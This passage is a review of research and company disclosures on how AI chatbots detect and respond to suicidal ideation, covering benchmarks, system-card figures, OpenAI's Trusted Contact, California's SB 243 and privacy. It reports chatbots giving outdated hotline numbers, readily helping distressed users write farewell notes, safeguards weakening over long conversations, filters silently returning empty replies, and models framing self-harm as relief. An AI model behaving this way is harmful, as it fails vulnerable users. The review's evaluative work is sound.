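The scores here measure agreement with one clinician. Claude Fable 5 costs about seven times as much per post as Haiku and had a lower macro F1, 0.520. It may have been worse at the task, or it may have classified some posts differently from the clinician and been right about the people who wrote them. Nobody followed up with those people, so the data don't show which explanation is correct.

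The study provides solid evidence that a moderation score is not a reliable measure of severity. Posts at neighbouring severity levels get overlapping scores, and the cut-offs that worked on one kind of text failed on another. This finding is narrower than the claim in the study's subtitle.

### Training a model specially for mental health

Krishnan and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Kalinich and others, *Evaluating the effect of mental health fine-tuning relative to other model characteristics on LLM safety performance*, which found that models specially trained for mental health, medicine or safety did not reliably outperform the models they were built from. The study tested 127 models with openly available weights, from three families and ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They did three tasks, including detecting suicidal ideation, on machine-written text that psychiatrists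 had reviewed. Newer and larger models did better, as did models with general training in following instructions.

This comparison is large, but its detection task tested only whether models could tell if suicidal ideation was present, so it doesn't show whether special training helps them grade its severity. Much of the effect of model size may also come from the smallest models, which can fail at almost any task.

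*Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned for mental health did not consistently recognise mania or psychosis better than their base models, and that they struggled to give safe advice. In contrast, *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) found that fine-tuning let a one-billion-parameter model match larger ones in some categories.

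The results are compatible if the effect of training depends on its content. A model trained on many counselling conversations can learn how counsellors sound without learning where a particular rubric sets the boundaries between its categories. Training on the labels of the test task does teach those boundaries, along with any quirks of the data. Those quirks could be considerable in the 2025 study, because GPT-3.5 wrote the safe, borderline and unsafe variants of the texts.

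In *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) built a labelling scheme and classifiers for Chinese online counselling. They collected 11,000 messages from counselling dialogues, some with human counsellors and some with machines, and 3,800 social media posts. The scheme's 11 categories separate a suicide attempt from preparation and from a plan, active from passive ideation, and a person's own risk from a question about how to help a friend. A message can have more than one label.

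That is finer than most schemes. Unlike the posts in *Beyond the Flag*, most of the text is unrelated to suicide, self-injury or aggression (10,754 of 15,010 labels). Passive ideation has 1,379 labels, nearly as many as the 1,430 for active ideation. The most severe categories are much smaller, with 118 labels for attempts and only 22 for preparation. A test on a fifth of the data would include four or five cases of preparation, so one more miss would lower recall for that category by at least 20 percentage points.

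Three psychology undergraduates labelled the data. In early trials their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57. After the team revised the scheme, kappa stayed above 0.7 in every large batch. The team's rule was to send back any batch below 0.6 for revision until it passed, which would produce acceptable agreement even if the students understood the messages no better than before.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a category alone can't show whether someone will act, and they follow detection with a risk assessment suited to the category. Unlike a moderation score, this approach keeps grading separate from responding and lets the person correct a wrong first guess.

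Few other classifiers come with labels by clinicians. Byun and colleagues released six detection models with CRADLE Bench.

### Judging questions, replies and banners

A chatbot can respond to risk without producing a label, so researchers often score only the reply. In a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, clinicians graded questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers then asked chatbots the same questions. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, the chatbots answered intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. ChatGPT also kept referring users to an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line.

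The wrong number is purely a failure of responding, since ChatGPT had evidently detected the need for a hotline. The inconsistency is harder to classify. A question with an intermediate grade might come from a student, a worried parent or someone in danger. The test included no conversation that could distinguish them, so the system had to guess, and some variation is to be expected.

McBain's *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* reports that three models tended to rate replies to people with suicidal thoughts too favourably. Two of the three nevertheless did as well as mental-health professionals or better. Researchers who use a language model to grade chatbots should therefore compare its ratings with human ones to check whether it is too generous.

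Some products respond with a fixed message instead. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a test of a consumer health chatbot that is supposed to show a crisis banner. The banner appeared in 4 of 14 written cases with suicidal ideation. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor for a safety feature. The test doesn't show whether the classifier behind the banner missed the signs or detected them but gave a score below the threshold for display. Moen also cites a test in which none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. Chatbots can fail a standard with many parts for quite different reasons.

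Results also go out of date quickly. *Between Help and Harm*, which compared five models, found significant improvements in safety from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 nano, so readers can learn little about a current product from a percentage reported without a model version.

### Good recognition and poor referral

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, describes research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI.

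Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they finalized a list of about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance. A language model had drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The researchers ran 25 models three times each, and a panel of three language models decided which criteria each final reply met. The panel agreed with individual clinicians (kappa 0.73) more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

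The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71%. The table shows the median for some groups of criteria.

| What the reply should do | Criteria met by the median model |
|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% |
| Show compassion | 85% |
| Identify the crisis | 83% |
| Point to suitable help | 70% |
| Calm the situation | 46% |

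The headline result is that models missed at least one criterion about pointing to help in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for identifying the crisis. Missing a criterion is much less serious than not referring someone at all. In the 200 failures that the researchers examined, models offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. They offered no route anywhere in the conversation in 5.5%. If the sample is typical, that is about 2% of the conversations in which models recognised the crisis. In about another 4%, a route appeared earlier but not in the final reply.

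The finding of good recognition also needs qualifying. Models met every identification criterion in about 68% of the conversations where the researchers could measure the gap, so they missed at least one in nearly a third. But these criteria test noticing only indirectly, because they assess what the reply says. Clinicians agreed less on identification than on any other group of criteria, because the instructions didn't settle whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding without naming it. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20% of the identification criteria, the lowest share of any model, yet it was one of the three judges that decided whether other models' replies met them. It may well be able to notice a crisis when asked to look for one, but not mention it in its own replies.

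To find out why replies fell short, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that had failed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model had not preferred the reply that met the criterion but could identify it once shown the criterion. For only 4%, it could not tell the two apart. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from models judging replies differently from clinicians, rather than failing to recognise what the clinicians asked for. The clinicians' judgement may be better, but the experiment doesn't test that. Testing it would require evidence on how people fare after each kind of reply.

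Longer replies met more criteria, which complicates the ranking. The leading model's replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 for the group, and a simple adjustment for length moves that model from first place to seventh. A person in distress may not read a reply that long, and the criteria don't measure whether they would.

Like DeepSuiMind, the benchmark contains only positive cases, so it can't measure false alarms. Its closest comparison of indirect and direct language is between users who express vague misery and users who are explicit about harm. The average scores were almost the same, at 71.6% and 70.7%. But the two kinds of conversation are scored on different criteria, so similar scores don't show that models notice both equally well.

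One product in the study returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34% of conversations that showed escalating agitation but under 1% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored these empty responses as safe.

### Tests over many turns

Most of these tests use one message or a few, while people may talk to a chatbot for hours. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) measured how a long conversation affects detection. They took 400 clinician-checked statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them into psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations after up to 200 turns. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

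F1 fell in every model family as the conversations grew longer, while the clinicians' average stayed at 0.86. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models did better than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the conversation affected F1 more than its length did, and the largest fall came with text designed to mislead the models. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy conversations but only 38% in the misleading ones. This takes operators little effort and is worth doing with any prompted safety classifier.

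The design is a good test of whether a model still notices a statement when a lot of other text surrounds it. However, the inserted statement always contained the evidence the model needed. Someone who mentions a debt on Monday, gives away a pet on Wednesday and thanks the chatbot for everything on Friday may never write a sentence that would count as suicidal ideation by itself. To test whether a model recognizes such cases, researchers would have to spread the evidence over several messages.

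*AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Transluce that tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied anonymised patterns from a week of real chats, which Transluce used to build the simulations. Newer models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly. But most too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note or fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress was apparent.

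Transluce's chief scientist said that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests. A model that helps may have detected the distress and still prioritized the task, so its help alone doesn't prove this claim.

Mpathic, a company that tests AI products, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when risk was subtle or emerged slowly. GeekWire adds that the models often recognised signs of distress, but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic sells help with this problem, but its results agree with those of Rein and colleagues.

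*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as users sent more signals of risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. A test that checks only whether a chatbot notices risk would miss this problem, because the model's replies did change in response to the signals.

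In *DistressBench*, chatbots scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single messages. Rein and colleagues do not conclude that models get worse over a conversation, because the longer conversations may be harder or have stricter criteria. Scoring only the last reply also contributes to the gap. In 21% of the sampled failures with several turns, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply.

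The researchers tried to measure deterioration directly by having clinicians label each turn, but dropped the attempt when Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03, hardly better than chance. The same clinicians had reached 0.64 when judging final replies against written criteria. *It is the journey, not the destination* argues that risk often builds up over an extended conversation and that tests of single end points miss it. The argument is persuasive, but with agreement this low, researchers don't yet have labels that show the turn at which a chatbot should have acted.

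## Evidence from systems in use

Companies that run chatbots can see what real users write and how safeguards respond, while outside testers can only simulate these conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results. Most of these results measure how well a chatbot replies, and very few show how often a classifier misses a user at risk.

### OpenAI's counts of users and messages

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure includes indirect language, but it is a share of messages rather than users and covers ideation as well as intent. Neither figure gives the number of users who hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them.

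OpenAI defines its categories in internal guides and mentions a system that flags conversations, but it does not publish that system's error rates. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably when cases are so rare. The reason is that the share of users a system flags depends on its mistakes as well as on the number of true cases:

share flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate.

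If 0.15% of users had suicidal thoughts, a system with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 0.235% of users, more than one and a half times the true share. It would flag 0.1% even if no user had suicidal thoughts. An operator that knows both error rates can correct the count, but outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a weekly figure of 1.35 million people, compared with 1.2 million in earlier reports. The figure is higher because NPR applied the same 0.15% to a larger number of users, so it is not evidence of an increase.

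OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsuitable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. It gives no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On more than 1,000 test conversations, suitable replies rose from 77% to 91%, so unsuitable ones fell by 61%. In a supplement to the model's system card (a document describing its safety tests), OpenAI reports a smaller gain on another test, where the score for messages about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and failures fell by 47%. OpenAI chose hard cases for both tests and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

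Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental-health topics in the review, they agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%, because chance agreement would rise from 50% to 68%. The improvement over GPT-4o is large enough to be credible, but clinicians evidently differ a good deal on what a suitable reply is.

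### Safeguards over long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer many messages later that breaks its own rules. A more sensitive classifier for the first message would not prevent this failure, because the chatbot already detects the risk at the start.

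Two months later, OpenAI reported that its newest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026, it reported that a further update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two results must come from different tests, because a model that is already 95% reliable could not improve by 50%. The rate of safe responses cannot exceed 100%, so the starting rate was at most 67% if the 50% is a relative increase, or at most 50% if it means percentage points. The earlier version therefore failed in at least a third of these cases, though OpenAI had designed them to be hard.

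Risk can also emerge across separate chats. OpenAI has a model write short notes about earlier signs of danger, called safety summaries. In tests on suicide and self-harm, these notes improved safe responses by 39%. Graders gave them 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation, and the user might not know why. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping the notes for a short time and using them only for serious concerns.

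### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they also judge the risk to be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with a suggestion to check in and no quotations from the chat.

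Human review can stop false alarms, but reviewers never see people whom the automated system missed. The feature also depends on enrolment. Suppose 1,000 adults are at serious risk and 5% of them have enrolled with a trusted contact. If monitoring detects 80% of those 50 people and reviewers approve 90% of the alerts, 36 contacts receive a message. Perfect detection would raise this to 45, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 72.

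OpenAI has not said how many people have enrolled. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a spokesperson said only that adoption was good. An NPR producer who opened a new account saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, the voice version of ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work with voice, but ChatGPT may mention it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

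Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in its peer support groups had asked to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would respond to a chatbot's prompt, because many believe they are a burden to others. If Lockman is right, the feature is least likely to reach people whose indirect language is about being a burden. Offering it to every new user before any crisis might help and would not require a classifier.

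### Anthropic's classifier and tests of Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of its chatbot, for moments when someone might benefit from support. When it flags one, a banner offers a helpline or a chat with a trained person. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, and Anthropic's published protocol also covers people who ask how to help someone else, so the number of banners would not show how many users have suicidal thoughts. Flagging this broadly makes sense because an unneeded banner does little harm, but Anthropic gives no recall or false alarm rate for the classifier.

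Anthropic's published tests concern Claude's replies. The December tests included clear requests for dangerous help, harmless questions and ambiguous messages, among them indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic reported that its three newest models replied suitably to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clear requests and refused almost none of the harmless questions. It gave no separate result for the ambiguous messages, though that result would have been the most informative about indirect suicidal language.

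In another test, Anthropic had Claude models continue real conversations in which older models had sometimes replied badly. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, against 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Real conversations are a better source than invented ones, but people who press a feedback button may not be typical users, and those in the most danger may never press it.

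Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results for several models with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude.ai adds to every conversation. The table shows the share of suitable replies to single risky messages and the share of longer conversations in which the model behaved suitably throughout.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Single messages, Claude.ai | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, Claude.ai |
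|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The single-message test is too easy to separate the models. On longer conversations, written instructions raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%, a much larger difference than that between any two models. Other companies that build products on Claude do not get these instructions automatically, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar ones. An outside test of a consumer app may therefore be of little use for judging another product that uses the same model.

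A margin of error of 14 points is about what 50 independent conversations would produce. A system that passed all 50 could still have a true failure rate of up to 6%. A Claude model also wrote the simulated users' messages from experts' instructions, so the test can include only the kinds of hint that the experts described or the model produced on its own.

In December, Opus 4.5 scored 86% on longer conversations without a system prompt, compared with 60% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the two figures do not establish a decline. Its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 did report some regressions on suicide and self-harm, but changes to the system prompt largely corrected them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports mental-health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

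Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor did. This is useful when users express such thoughts indirectly, because their answers can clarify what they meant. The reviewers also found that the model sometimes described self-harm as a source of relief, even while discouraging it. A classifier applied only to users' messages would not detect this problem in the model's replies.

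Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers posing as teenagers signalled a crisis.

### Measured results from other systems

In 2017, before chatbots checked messages for suicide risk, Facebook began using machine learning to find worrying posts. The system analysed friends' comments as well as the post, so a reply asking whether the author was all right could help flag a post that was vague by itself. Staff reviewed the flagged posts and could ask emergency services to check on someone. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. This count of interventions does not show how many of those people were in danger, how many others the system missed, or whether the visits helped.

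Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages, uses a model to move people at high risk to the front of the queue. It has reported that the model identifies 86% of people at severe, imminent risk from their first messages. Recall is easier to measure here than on Facebook, because a counsellor eventually speaks to people the model ranked low as well as those it ranked high. A missed hint also does less harm, because the person waits longer but still gets a response. But the recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of other texters the model also moves forward.

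The developer of Ash, the mental-health chatbot whose classifier missed a user's private code, has published one of the few miss rates for a chatbot in use. A language model screened 20,000 real conversations, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged. They found that crisis resources were missing from three conversations that mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent and from none that showed suicide risk. The three misses are 0.38% of the flagged conversations, far below the failure rates on test sets. The developer calls this rate a lower bound because the count excludes hints that both the classifier and the screening model missed. Users of a mental-health app may also disclose their thoughts more directly than users of a general chatbot.

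### What single cases can show

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, in which Rottenberg had confided in a "therapist" persona called Harry.

The record shows that a person can tell a chatbot what she hides from everyone else, including a professional. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to her, so the record does not show a failure to detect suicidal language. Nobody knows whether she contacted the line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be true, but her daughter might have confided in nobody even without the chatbot, and one case is not enough to tell. Holly Wilcox, who directs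 a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that someone with suicidal intent needs to be connected to a trained person, not just advised to call one.

Cases like this can reveal a type of failure, which researchers can then test for, but they cannot give a miss rate. The public learns about them when someone has died, relatives have found the messages and the family has decided to speak. Nobody counts the people who received a poor reply and survived, or those who received a good one. A chatbot that failed one person in ten and a chatbot that failed one in a thousand could produce the same number of newspaper stories if the second had a hundred times as many users in distress.

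Lawsuits can make private documents public, but a complaint contains one side's allegations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to the complaint, he had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and in his last exchange with it he wrote about coming home to the character. A classifier would have little basis for flagging that last exchange without the earlier disclosures.

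In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Other families have brought similar cases against several AI companies. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue.

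### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, may make some operators' figures public. Operators must have and publish a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

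The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. A clinical interview scale such as the C-SSRS would presumably qualify, but it works by interviewing the person, which a classifier doesn't do. The requirement could be read strictly, so that an operator must compare its classifier with clinical interviews, or loosely, so that it can have experts write the categories and never test whether the flags are right. Anthropic calls its approach evidence-based and cites in-house expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but its protocol contains no validation results. It is also unclear whether someone who only hints at suicidal ideation has "expressed" it under the law.

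The number of referrals is a poor measure of detection. Suppose two operators each have a million users, 1,500 of whom have suicidal thoughts, and issue one referral to each user they flag.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| People with suicidal thoughts referred | 1,350 | 300 |
| Other people referred | 9,985 | 10,984 |
| Total referrals reported | 11,335 | 11,284 |

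The reported totals differ by less than 1%, but operator B misses 1,200 people and operator A only 150. A rise in referrals from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean more distress, better detection, more users or a lower threshold.

A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and to refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it.

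### Figures that operators could publish

Operators already have some of the missing figures. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether each alert to a trusted contact is justified, so the share they reject would show how often the automated system raises a false alarm at that threshold. Publishing that share would not reveal anything about individual users.

Counting misses takes more work, because someone has to read conversations that the system did not flag. Operator A has about 989,000 unflagged users, of whom 150 have suicidal thoughts. A random sample of 10,000 would include one or two of them, too few to estimate recall. A second, more sensitive detector could narrow the search. If it picked out 20,000 unflagged users, including 100 of the 150, reviewers who read the conversations of a random 2,000 would expect to find about ten. They could then estimate that the classifier had missed at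 least about 100 people. They should still read some conversations that neither system flagged. They should also publish separate results for direct and indirect language and, with volunteers' help, for users of different ages, languages and other groups.

The least is known about what happens after a system flags a user. On a help page for Claude users, Anthropic cites studies in which crisis counselling reduced distress. Those studies support sending people to a helpline, but they don't show how many people call after seeing a banner. Operators could publish the share of flagged users who open the banner's link, and ask willing users some days later whether they reached anyone and whether it helped. They could also compare two versions of a banner by showing each to a random half of flagged users. If few users seek help after seeing a banner, that would be a reason to improve the response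 before spending more on detection.

### Privacy and the harms of wrongful intervention

All of these safeguards require software to read intimate conversations, mostly those of people in no danger. Many users confide in a chatbot because they expect no one else to find out. Scanning creates a record that an operator could misuse, leak or have to hand over to a court. Even an organisation that exists to help people can lose their trust this way. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a customer-service software company it had founded. The charity had argued that the data could not identify anyone, but it ended the arrangement within days of the report.

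The usual reply is that a chatbot has to process every message anyway, so a classifier that only triggers a helpline banner adds little intrusion. This argument is convincing if the operator doesn't store the result or use it for anything else. It is weaker for safety summaries, which keep information about a person's distress for later, and for Trusted Contact, where employees read the conversation. Trusted Contact addresses part of the objection by letting users choose the contact, remove them at any time and keep the chat private from them. Safety summaries are harder to justify by consent unless users know about them and can see them.

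Sending the police is a much greater intrusion. A visit can frighten or humiliate someone who was joking or writing fiction, and it may lead to detention or treatment against a person's will. Supporters of involuntary treatment argue that it is sometimes necessary to save a life. The World Health Organization wrote in 2021 that coercive practices lack evidence of any benefit, while there is significant evidence that they cause physical and psychological harm. That judgement covers coercion in mental-health care generally, and some emergency visits surely save lives. But an operator that calls the police because of an ambiguous message has no published evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

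OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. It may report threats to others after human review. The distinction is reasonable, since a person in distress can often choose whether to accept help, while the target of a threat has no such choice.

Fear of intervention also affects what a chatbot should tell people about helplines. Anthropic's reviewers approved when Fable 5.1 avoided promising that crisis lines never contact emergency services, because that could be false. They objected when it reinforced users' fears about seeking help or dwelt on bad experiences with crisis services. A chatbot can meet both standards by explaining when a helpline might involve emergency services and letting the person decide whether to call.
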